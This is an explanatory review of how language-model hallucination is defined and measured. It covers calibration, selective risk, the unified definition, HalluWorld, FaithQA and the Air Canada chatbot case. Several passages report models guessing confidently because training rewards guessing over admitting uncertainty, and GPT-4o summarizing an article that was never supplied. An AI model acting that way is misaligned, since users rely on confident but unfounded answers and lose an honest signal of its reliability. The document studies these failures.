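# Hallucination in language models: competing definitions, and how far clarification, dialogue design and retraining reduce it

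## Background: how language models answer and how they go wrong

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on a large language model, a computer program that continues text. When a user types a question, the model produces a reply a small piece at a time. Some replies are wrong, and these tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about which errors the word should cover. In this section, a hallucination is a wrong answer worded as if it were right.

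### Training

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A good model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It may spread the probability thinly over many dates after "This person was born on", but the procedure still outputs one. The method for picking a token is called decoding. Some settings always pick the most likely token and others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers when asked again.

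The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers in a large model. Pretraining sets their values. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction they adjust the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Whatever the finished model has taken from the text exists only in its parameters, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a fact. They test behaviour instead, and call a fact accessible if some equivalent wording of the question produces the right answer.

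After pretraining, a model continues documents well but answers people rather poorly, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example prompts with good replies and adjust its parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, which are scored using human preferences, a second model or an automatic check, and the parameters are adjusted to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. Any such change to the parameters after pretraining counts as retraining.

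*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the techniques effective against hallucination. Its effect depends on what the scoring rewards, though. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that further training makes hallucination worse when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, because a confident guess then has the better expected score.

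### The prompt, the conversation and retrieval

In ordinary use, the model's parameters stay fixed. Its other source of information is the prompt, which is all the text it has when it starts to reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. Earlier messages can clarify a question that makes no sense alone, such as "Which tribe did he lead?" after a message about Geronimo.

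In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a document collection or on the web that match the question and adds them to the prompt before the model replies. This can supply a fact that the model's parameters lack, such as yesterday's election result, but it does not guarantee that the answer will be consistent with the passages.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, tested two small models on questions that the reference material in the prompt answered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the rates to 0% and 6%, but it also made Llama withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. The drop is so large that inability to stay within the material cannot explain the original rates,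 and the models filled gaps by default when they lacked the instruction. Results from two small models are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### Abstention, hedging and calibration

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". It hedges when it gives an answer but expresses doubt with words such as "I think" or "might". Kim and colleagues group abstentions and low-confidence answers together as expressed uncertainty, because readers can take either as a warning that the model may be wrong.

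In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) sort the wording of answers into three levels: hedged, qualified ("likely", "generally") and assertive ("definitely"). They classify a plain statement with no marker as qualified. They score a reply that only asks for missing information as an abstention, but if the reply also offers a candidate answer, they score that answer. It is fair to keep clarifying questions out of the error rate, but counting them as abstentions groups them with refusals to answer, which a user would experience quite differently. Sadi and colleagues recommend that future evaluations score clarification as a separate outcome.

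Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on certain days, it should rain on 30% of those days. Likewise, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability should be right.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 days of the year a probability of 1/365 of being a stranger's birthday. Its calibration is perfect, but if it has to name a date, it will nearly always be wrong. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the model's wording will reflect its uncertainty. The user doesn't see the probabilities, only a sentence such as "She was born on 3 July", which gives no hint that the model gave every other date the same probability.

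### Coverage and selective risk

When a model is allowed to abstain, one number is not enough to describe its performance. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and for the other 20 it abstains or asks for more information.

- Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers: 80/100 = 80%.
- Selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong: 20/80 = 25%.

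Ordinary accuracy, which counts right answers over all the questions, would be 60%.

Either figure can mislead on its own. A model that answered only the five easiest questions, all correctly, would have a selective risk of zero and be nearly useless. If the original model also answered its 20 remaining questions and got 5 of them right, its accuracy would rise to 65%, but its wrong answers would rise from 20 to 35. Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra errors depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it.

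A useful confidence signal lets a model avoid more errors for each correct answer it withholds. Suppose the original model withholds the 20 answers it is least confident about, and 12 of those are wrong. Coverage drops to 60% and selective risk falls to 8/60, or about 13%, but the user also misses 8 correct answers. If the confidence signal carried no information, the 20 withheld answers would contain only 5 errors on average, and selective risk would stay at 25% despite the lower coverage. A claim that a method reduced the number of hallucinations is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many questions the model still answers.

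### Three wrong answers with different origins

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, describes a May 2025 test in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Assume that the date appears nowhere in the training text. This is likely enough for a computer scientist's birthday, though three wrong dates do not prove it. Then the model has nothing to go on. Spelling follows patterns that a model can pick up from other words, but no quantity of other people's birthdays reveals this one. Kalai and colleagues turn the point into a theorem by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false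 ones. Use the model as a classifier, so that a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this classifier on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their probability in the training distribution.

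The stranger's birthday from above shows how the bound works. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects everything, including the right date, and misclassifies half of the test mixture. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and a model that picks evenly among 365 dates is wrong about 99.7% of the time. The bound does not rule out a model that avoids these errors by always replying "I don't know", but only because that model's δ would be large, since it would give that reply far more probability than the reply has in the training text.

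In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. These results explain why errors arise in pretraining, but they do not show that the errors must remain whatever developers do afterwards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already noted that later training reduces hallucination, at some loss of calibration.

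Neither rewording the birthday question nor asking the user what they meant will help, because the question was clear. The model has to get the date through retrieval or new training, and otherwise it should abstain. Retrieval helps only if the retrieved passages contain the date. Kim and colleagues found that even methods that bring in outside knowledge often failed on errors that no rewording could correct, and they suggest that success depends on whether the added material supplies the missing fact.

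Other errors concern facts that the model's parameters do hold. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there. That example reverses the question, but rewording a question without changing its meaning can also affect whether the model answers correctly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrases that they had checked for identical meaning, with random decoding switched off. In the worst case, 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, even though average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points.

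A search would fix the Oasis answer too, but it would mean fetching a document for a fact the model already has. Options that take less work are to rephrase the question or to let the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Calderon and colleagues argue that developers need a bigger model or more training data to fix missing facts, but better training after pretraining to fix facts that are stored but hard to reach.

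The last example comes from Sadi and colleagues, who took a trivia question about Geronimo's tribe and removed his name, leaving "Of which tribe was this chief?" Without earlier conversation to identify "this chief", the question has no determinate answer. A model that replies "Apache" has chosen a chief itself and would be right only by luck. Its parameters may well hold the tribe of every chief in the encyclopedia, but they can't show which chief the user means. Rewording the question as "This chief belonged to which tribe?" doesn't help either, because it still doesn't identify him. Retrieval could make things worse, because the search might find a page about a different chief and give the user a well-sourced answer about the wrong man.

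Only the user can say who was meant, so the model should ask, but models seldom do. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models it tested, which ranged from 8 billion to over 120 billion parameters, asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and the larger ones were not clearly better.

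The three mistakes look the same to a reader, who sees a short, fluent statement with no indication of where it came from. Anyone trying to fix one must first find out which kind it is.

### Three remedies

A clarifying question asks the user for a missing detail, which the model then has in its prompt when it answers. Conversation design guides the conversation through instructions or steps that a developer sets in advance, such as the sentence that kept the two small models within their reference material. Retraining changes the model itself, so it behaves differently in every later conversation. These methods overlap in practice, because a developer who wants a model to ask more questions can either instruct it to do so or retrain it to ask without being told.

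## Definitions that compare an answer with a source or with the world

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what researchers compare it with. The birthday answers in the previous section were factually false, but early language researchers used the word for output unconnected to the text the model was working from. Later groups used the word for other comparisons, so the error rates in their papers often measure different things.

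### Translation and summarization

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision work by Baker and Kanade, where it meant a useful technique, adding plausible detail to an image, for example to sharpen a blurred picture. Researchers in image captioning later used the term for an error, mentioning an object that is not in the picture.

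In machine translation, hallucination meant output unrelated to the input. Sometimes a misspelling or a change of capitals in the source sentence causes it. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, also studied two forms that occur without any such change. Detached translations have little to do with the source, and oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases. The paper places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, accordingly don't count a mistranslated name as a hallucination, however serious the mistake. They also found that many fluent hallucinations keep some of the source's content, so they distinguish fully detached translations from strongly detached ones.

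Summaries needed a lower threshold, because a summary can follow an article closely and still get one detail wrong. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of it lacks support in the document. A paraphrase is fine, and so is anything a reader could infer. They divide the unsupported material in two:

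- An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. One system summarized an article about the race for mayor of London with the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but it does not say that he had held it.
- An extrinsic hallucination brings in material from elsewhere. Another system dated the election to 2016. The date was correct, but it was not in the article.

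Ji and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, but they draw the line differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, for example if a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved when the article gives 2019. They call it extrinsic if it can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. The phrase about Khan is then extrinsic, because the article doesn't include enough about his past to confirm or refute it. Two papers that report a rate of intrinsic hallucination may therefore have classified the same sentence differently.

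Maynez and colleagues tested their definition on 500 BBC articles. Three annotators checked one-sentence summaries by four systems, along with the sentence a journalist had written to introduce each article. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked. Depending on the system, 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries were hallucinated, as were 76.9% of the journalists' sentences.

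By this measure, the journalists did worse than the best system. Their introductions often held true information that the rest of the article didn't repeat, and 73.1% of them contained extrinsic material. Only 7.4% contained an intrinsic hallucination, against 16.9% to 19.9% for the systems. But when annotators checked the systems' extrinsic hallucinations against Wikipedia and web searches, they found over 90% to be erroneous. (A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so some of the additions counted as erroneous may have been disputed rather than false.) The systems are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The measure is still weak, because checking for support in the source can't distinguish a writer who knows more than the article from a program that invents details.

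Researchers disagree about whether a model may add true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance is very low in summarization but higher in open-ended chat, where a reply should also be engaging. They count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training text, because the address wasn't in the input.

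### Truth about the world

Because a chatbot often has no source document, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two types, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses. A faithfulness error contradicts the source the model was given or lacks support in it, while a factual error is false about the world, whatever the source says. An answer can contain either error without the other. For example, if a company's press release gives the wrong revenue, a summary that repeats the figure contains a factual error but no faithfulness error.

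Surveys also draw these boundaries differently. Huang and colleagues count claims that nobody can verify as factuality hallucinations, although such claims may be true. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues divide hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, and with knowledge of the world. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), even a correct statement counts as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, so a lucky guess at a birthday would count. This rule makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the next guess will also be right, but outsiders can rarely apply it because they can rarely search a model's training text. The same survey uses "faithfulness" to mean following the user's instructions, so its faithfulness failures are closer to what other researchers call intent hallucination.

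*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers have not agreed on categories, and calls for a common scheme.

### A single definition with adjustable parts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, proposes a common scheme. It argues that all earlier definitions have the same structure and differ only in a few choices. In this scheme, an evaluator has to specify four things to judge a model's output y for an input x.

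- **The reference world, W**, fixes what is true for the task. It consists of possible states, possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed. In practice, W might be a news article, a database or a chess program.
- **The view function, V**, picks out the part of W that is available to the model for this input. When a model answers from memory, V is empty, but W still exists.
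- **The conflict policy, P**, settles what happens when sources disagree, for instance "retrieved documents override the model's memory".
- **The truth function, T**, takes a claim and labels it true, false or unknown, given W and P.

The evaluator also splits the output into separate claims, a set written C(y). The definition is then:

y hallucinates if and only if at least one claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false

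One false claim is enough, and any number of unknown ones is not.

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which the prompt contains the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. They expect a summarization researcher to call this reply a hallucination and a question-answering researcher to accept it.

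When W contains both the passage and general knowledge, the conflict policy determines the verdict. The reply claims that Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. If the passage overrides general knowledge, the second claim is false because the passage gives an address, so the reply is a hallucination. If general knowledge overrides the passage, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination. The answer "221B Baker Street" would get the opposite verdict in each case.

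This works only if the two statements conflict. One could deny that they do, since Holmes lives in Baker Street in the stories and nowhere in reality. An evaluator who spelled out both claims this way would find them true under either policy. The remaining complaint would be that the user probably wanted the address from the stories, and none of the four components covers that.

The second case is a summary of an earnings report. The article says that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion in the third quarter and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed the shortfall on supply chain disruption. The model writes that TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion, and that Smith praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges. W is the article, the model can see all of it, and P forbids outside knowledge from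 overriding it. The claims come out as follows:

- TechCorp reported revenue of $2.1 billion: true.
- TechCorp exceeded expectations: false, since the article says it missed them.
- Smith praised the company's strong performance: false, according to Liu and colleagues, because the article has her explaining a shortfall.
- The company had supply chain problems: true. (Liu and colleagues do not list this claim.)

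The second claim alone is enough to make the summary a hallucination. The third is less clear, because Smith could have explained a shortfall and also praised her staff, and nothing in the article rules that out. It can be labeled "false" only because Liu and colleagues added a rule to W for this example, which treats the article as complete as well as authoritative, so that anything not in it didn't happen.

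### Whether it absorbs the earlier definitions

Liu and colleagues claim that their definition subsumes the earlier ones. This claim depends heavily on that rule about completeness. Suppose TechCorp was founded in 1998 but the article does not mention this. The table shows how the definitions treat four possible summary sentences if the article is authoritative but not complete.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithfulness error? | Factual error? | Hallucination under the unified definition? |
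|---|---|---|---|
| "TechCorp exceeded expectations" (the article correctly says it missed them) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "TechCorp was founded in 1998" (true, not in the article) | Yes | No | No, unknown |
| "TechCorp was founded in 1989" (false, not in the article) | Yes | Yes | No, unknown |
| "Revenue was $2.1 billion" (copied from the article, but suppose the article is wrong) | No | Yes | No |

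Summarization researchers worry about errors like the invented founding date in the third row, but it is not a hallucination under the unified definition. Leaving out such errors can greatly lower the measured rate. In the BBC study, an automatic classifier found that 20.4% of the best system's summaries contradicted the article, while annotators found unsupported material in 73.1%. The classifier was crude and also flagged 20.0% of the journalists' sentences. Even so, a developer who stopped counting unsupported claims and counted only contradictions could, without changing the system, report a fall of more than two-thirds in hallucinations.

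One way to close the gap is to declare the article complete, as in the TechCorp example, so that both founding dates become false. But then "TechCorp did not replace its finance chief" becomes true just because the article mentions no replacement, and Maynez and colleagues would presumably call that sentence unsupported. Another way is to count unknown claims as hallucinations, but this changes the definition, and Liu and colleagues say that claims nobody can evaluate should not automatically count. The best repair is probably to read every sentence of a summary as if it began "The article says that", which makes any unsupported sentence a false claim about the article. This fits within the definition, but it depends entirely on how the output is turned into claims, which Liu and colleagues leave to whoever designs the test.

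The unified definition fits translation less well. Under it, a mistranslated name is a hallucination because it is a false claim about the source, but Guerreiro, Voita and Martins do not count it as one. A translation that repeats one correct phrase ten times contains no false claim, yet translation researchers call it a hallucination. The unified definition is therefore better understood as a template for stating what counts as a hallucination in a given test than as a summary of how everyone has used the term so far.

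### HalluWorld

That form is easiest to fill in for an artificial world, where a program has a record of every fact. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from three kinds of world: small grid-based game levels, chess positions, and recorded sessions of an AI agent typing commands into a Linux computer. They asked models questions about what had happened or would happen next. In the games and in chess, software computes the correct answers. For the Linux sessions, the labels are less reliable because a language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the recorded evidence and also rated whether the questions were answerable.

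Because the designers control each component, they can introduce a conflict and measure its effect. In chess, they showed models a correct diagram of the board in one condition, and in a second they added a line of standard notation with two pieces swapped. The error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.0% to 6.0% for OpenAI's o3. Extra text could increase errors even when it was accurate. On one game level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board explaining the rules and 42.0% of the time with a correct one.

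The benchmark also shows why a single figure for "hallucinations reduced" doesn't carry over from one setting to another. When Liu and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at maximum length before answering, its error rate on the Linux sessions fell from 20.8% to 13.8%, while in the grid games it rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. (Part of the first change may come from a larger allowance of output, since models without extended reasoning had only 256 tokens.)

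HalluWorld's questions about uncertainty, which test whether a model recognizes that the evidence is insufficient, raise the problem of unknown claims again. They were the hardest questions in the Linux sessions, where GPT-5.5 made errors on 23.1% of them, compared with 5.9% of all questions. When the right answer is "cannot determine", a definite answer is a claim whose status is unknown. The formal definition doesn't count such a claim as a hallucination, but HalluWorld does. In a game level with sealed rooms, for example, a model may correctly guess what is in a room it has never seen, but the expected answer is that it can't tell. HalluWorld's scoring is more sensible than the definition, because a guess presented as an observation serves the user badly. To match the scoring, the definition would have to treat a definite answer as including a second claim, that the evidence settles the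 question.

### Objections and replies

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* discusses three rival views. The first is that hallucination is mainly a matter of confidence, with models answering when they should abstain because their training rewards guessing. Liu and colleagues agree that abstention helps but point out that it does not correct a mistaken picture of the world. In their example, an agent fails to notice a "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent is well calibrated, it will admit that it is unsure how to continue, which avoids a false statement but doesn't get the form submitted.

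The reply is right about the task, but it reveals a problem in their own account. They say that hallucination is an inaccurate model of the world that becomes visible to the user, and that errors caused by bad incentives are something else. The formal definition cannot separate the two, because it depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays count as hallucinations under that definition whether the model held a mistaken belief or was guessing because training had rewarded guessing. An evaluator can apply the formal definition without knowing the cause, but reserving the word for mistaken beliefs requires evidence about what is going on inside the model.

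Liu and colleagues dispute the second view, that retrieval solves the problem. In the paper's terms, retrieval widens V by showing the model more of the reference world. They accept that this helps a lot with separate facts that someone has written down. But they argue that a model can still misread a passage or mishandle a conflict between passages, and that some answers have to be inferred because no document states them, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

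The third objection is a practical one: engineers already have separate tools for summaries, factual questions and web agents, and built them without agreeing on a definition. Liu and colleagues answer that a common framework can predict which remedies will transfer. Retrieval, for example, should help a lot with factual questions but little with running code, where the relevant truth is the state of the program. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as an explanation of known results, and a prediction made in advance and then confirmed would be stronger support. The framework already has a more modest benefit, which is that evaluators who have to write down W, V and P make clear what "40% fewer hallucinations" refers to.

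### The dispute over the word

Some critics object to the word "hallucination". In psychology, it means a perception without an outside stimulus. Ji and colleagues defend the analogy because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated perception, is hard to tell from the real thing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw finds the term appalling because it makes software sound human and plain errors sound like quirks. Other critics say the metaphor helps companies avoid responsibility for their products' output.

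"Fabrication" avoids the psychological connotations of "hallucination" and suits an invented citation, but it fits poorly when a model misreads a document in its input. "Confabulation" is another option, though researchers have since given it several technical meanings.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024, *Ethics and Information Technology*) prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", using it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth and tries to hide it, a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. They argue that language models are also indifferent to truth, so their true statements are true only by accident.

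If a false answer is like a misperception, the natural remedy is to give the model better information, and its true answers need no correction. Hicks and his co-authors' view implies that the true answers are suspect too, because the same process produced them, and that counting false ones misses the main defect. Their description fits pretraining best, since its objective does not reward truth as such. It fits less well once developers reward a model for correct answers and penalize it for wrong ones. The model's correct answers are then no longer accidental in the ordinary sense, though whether it "cares" about truth is a philosophical question.

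Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace such a well-established word as "hallucination". Keeping it does little harm to measurement, because a test that specifies its reference world and its claims gives the same result whichever word is used.

### What a practitioner has to decide

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because its support chatbot had misinformed them. The chatbot said travellers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after booking. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Someone testing a chatbot like this needs to make three decisions before counting errors.

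The first choice is which source to check the answer against. For fares, it should be the airline's current rules, dated, because an answer that was right last month may be wrong today. General knowledge about how airlines usually treat bereaved customers is no substitute, though a model that falls back on it can sound reasonable.

The tester must next choose which claims to check, and may check only those a customer could act on, since a false deadline matters more than a wrong remark about the airline's history. Among those, a claim that the rules don't support should count as an error even if nothing contradicts it, because the customer will still rely on it. The tester must also decide whether to count claims or whole answers. Under the unified definition, one false claim makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer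 with one claim fails 2% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims fails about 33% of the time. A developer could then lower the hallucination rate by having the chatbot make fewer claims per answer.

Finally, the tester has to decide which source prevails when sources conflict. For example, the search program may find an old policy page along with the new one, or a customer may insist that an agent promised a refund over the phone. The tester also has to put the rule for resolving conflicts in the chatbot's instructions, or the test will penalize the model for breaking a rule it was never given.

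## Definitions that compare an answer with what the user asked for

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) compares an answer with the user's own words. It defines an intent hallucination as an answer that does not do what the user asked, even if everything in the answer is true and agrees with its source.

### Dropped and invented requirements

Hao and colleagues break a request q into a set of short requirements, which they call constraints and write C(q). Ideally, the reply depends only on that set. An intent hallucination occurs when the model replies as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q):

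ideal reply: y drawn from P(· | C(q))

actual reply: y drawn from P(· | Ĉ(q)), where Ĉ(q) differs from C(q)

The error is an omission if Ĉ(q) lacks one of the user's constraints, and a misinterpretation if Ĉ(q) contains something the user never asked for or never supplied.

Hao and colleagues give an example of omission in which a user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed round the world. GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues call the reply factually accurate and say that the model dropped "from Spain". But "from Spain" could mean "in Spain's service", and it is doubtful that Magellan sailed round the world at all, because he died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition got home. Their appendix has a clearer case, in which the user rules out anyone born in England or Portugal and GPT-4o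 names Magellan anyway.

In one example of misinterpretation, a user asks GPT-4o to summarize "the following article" but supplies no article, and GPT-4o writes a summary anyway. The summary's sentences may all be true, but they don't summarize anything the user sent. Models can also change the task when input is missing. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o how well a response answered a query, but didn't include the query. GPT-4o ended up praising the response as a clear summary of the accompanying article.

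An evaluator can't observe Ĉ(q) directly in ordinary prose and has to infer it from the reply, often unreliably. If a user asks for seven words per line and the model writes eight, it may have ignored the number or miscounted. GPT-4o's remark about Magellan's birthplace suggests that the constraint had some effect on the reply. Hao and colleagues accept this and report that models often seem aware of what they are leaving out, particularly when the wrong answer is someone famous.

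The inference is easier when the output is a list of requirements. *Intent Engine* (2026) and *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) study models that turn a request for computing resources into settings a machine can apply. In one case, a user wanted a service placed with processor use below 40%, and the model Qwen3.5-9B added an unrequested requirement that the service run at the edge of the network. Both papers call such additions hallucinations. *Intent Engine* also counts wrong or missing values and malformed settings as hallucinations. Its system cut the combined score from 0.60 with a plain prompt to 0.09. Invented requirements almost disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were wrong or missing values.

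### The Constraint Score

To measure intent hallucination in prose, Hao and colleagues have GPT-4o extract the constraints from a request and judge whether the reply meets each one. Before that, GPT-4o checks whether the request includes all the material it refers to. Constraints of place, time, subject and action are mandatory and have a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important and have a weight of 2. Everything else is optional, with a weight of 1. The score is then:

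Constraint Score = (weight of satisfied constraints ÷ total weight) × 10

Take the request for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and whose birthplace was neither England nor Portugal. Suppose that the reply includes Magellan, that the other two names are fine, and that his voyage counts. One reasonable way to break the request down is this:

| Constraint | Type | Weight | Satisfied? |
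|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | Subject, mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| European | Place, mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| Sailed round the world | Action, mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| Before the 18th century | Time, mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| Three names | Quantity, important | 2 | Yes |
| Not born in England or Portugal | Exclusion, optional | 1 | No |

The satisfied weight is 14 out of 15, so the score is 9.3. Hao and colleagues treat 9 or more as strong adherence to the key constraints. One of their own examples of hallucination therefore gets nearly full marks, because their scheme classes exclusions as "optional". If the user had instead asked for explorers from Spain, Magellan would break a constraint of place. With four constraints (explorers, from Spain, sailed round the world, three names), the score would be 8/11 × 10, or 7.3.

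Anyone who adopts the score should set the weights for their own users, because an exclusion such as "without nuts" matters more than anything else in the recipe to someone with an allergy. The formula has no term for invented constraints, so a reply that does everything the user asked and then adds unrequested material still gets 10. Hao and colleagues also report the share of perfect replies (those that score exactly 10), which is safer to compare because it does not depend on the weights.

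They checked the score against people's judgments of 1,000 replies, half of them factual lists and half stories or poems. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 for a simpler method in which a model rates the whole reply from 1 to 10. The comparison somewhat favored the Constraint Score, because the annotators were told to calculate that score by hand. GPT-4o evidently applies the rubric much as people do, but the check didn't test whether the rubric captures what bothers users. It also included no requests with missing material.

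### FaithQA

Hao and colleagues used the score on FaithQA, their benchmark of 20,068 requests. In the omission tasks, models had to write factual lists, stories or poems that met several constraints. For the misinterpretation tasks, the researchers removed one necessary item from each request, such as one of three articles to be compared. A good reply had to point out the gap and either ask for the item or decline. To save money, they ran each model on a random sample of 150 requests per category and difficulty level. The table gives the share of perfect replies for four of the seven models.

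| Task | Requests in FaithQA | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lists | 3,000 | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Stories | 1,000 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| Poems | 1,000 | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Judging a response, one item missing | 3,210 | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 5,929 | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarizing three articles, one missing | 5,929 | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

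When something was missing, none of the seven models gave a perfect reply more than 29% of the time. The ranking of the models on these tasks is less trustworthy than that overall result. Mistral 7B, among the smallest models and easily the worst at lists, stories and poems, comes first on the last two rows. In an appendix table that seems to break down the response-judging task by missing item, the scores average about 2% for Mistral and 25% for GPT-4o, but the main results are 23% and 9%.

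Two of the paper's conclusions do not fit its own results for factual lists. One is that perfect replies consistently become rarer as constraints are added. FaithQA calls a request easy if it has up to four constraints and hard if it has more. Across seven models and three topics, the share of perfect replies fell from easy to hard requests in 16 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other five. Llama 3 70B rose from 48% to 66% on culture and from 52% to 63% on history, and GPT-4o rose from 42% to 53% on technology. The other two rises were one point each. An 18-point rise is hard to attribute to chance in samples of 150. Hao and colleagues also gave well-known topics fewer constraints and obscure topics more, so a fall from easy to hard may reflect the obscurity of the topic as much as the number of constraints.

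Hao and colleagues also conclude that fact-checking becomes less useful as models grow. They base this on a column that they define as the percentage of hallucinated replies that are factually accurate. On easy culture questions, it is 54.9% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. A fact-checker would miss these replies because they contain nothing false. By that definition, fact-checking would catch a larger share of GPT-4o's hallucinated replies than of GPT-4o mini's, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The same pattern holds for all three topics at both levels of difficulty, and for the larger and smaller Llama models. The conclusion would follow if the column held the percentage of hallucinated replies that contain a factual error. Either the definition or the conclusion must be wrong, so developers can't rely on the column to decide whether fact-checking is enough.

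### What newer models do

The models tested on FaithQA date from 2024 and include no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, so its scores are out of date. Newer studies test omission and missing input separately.

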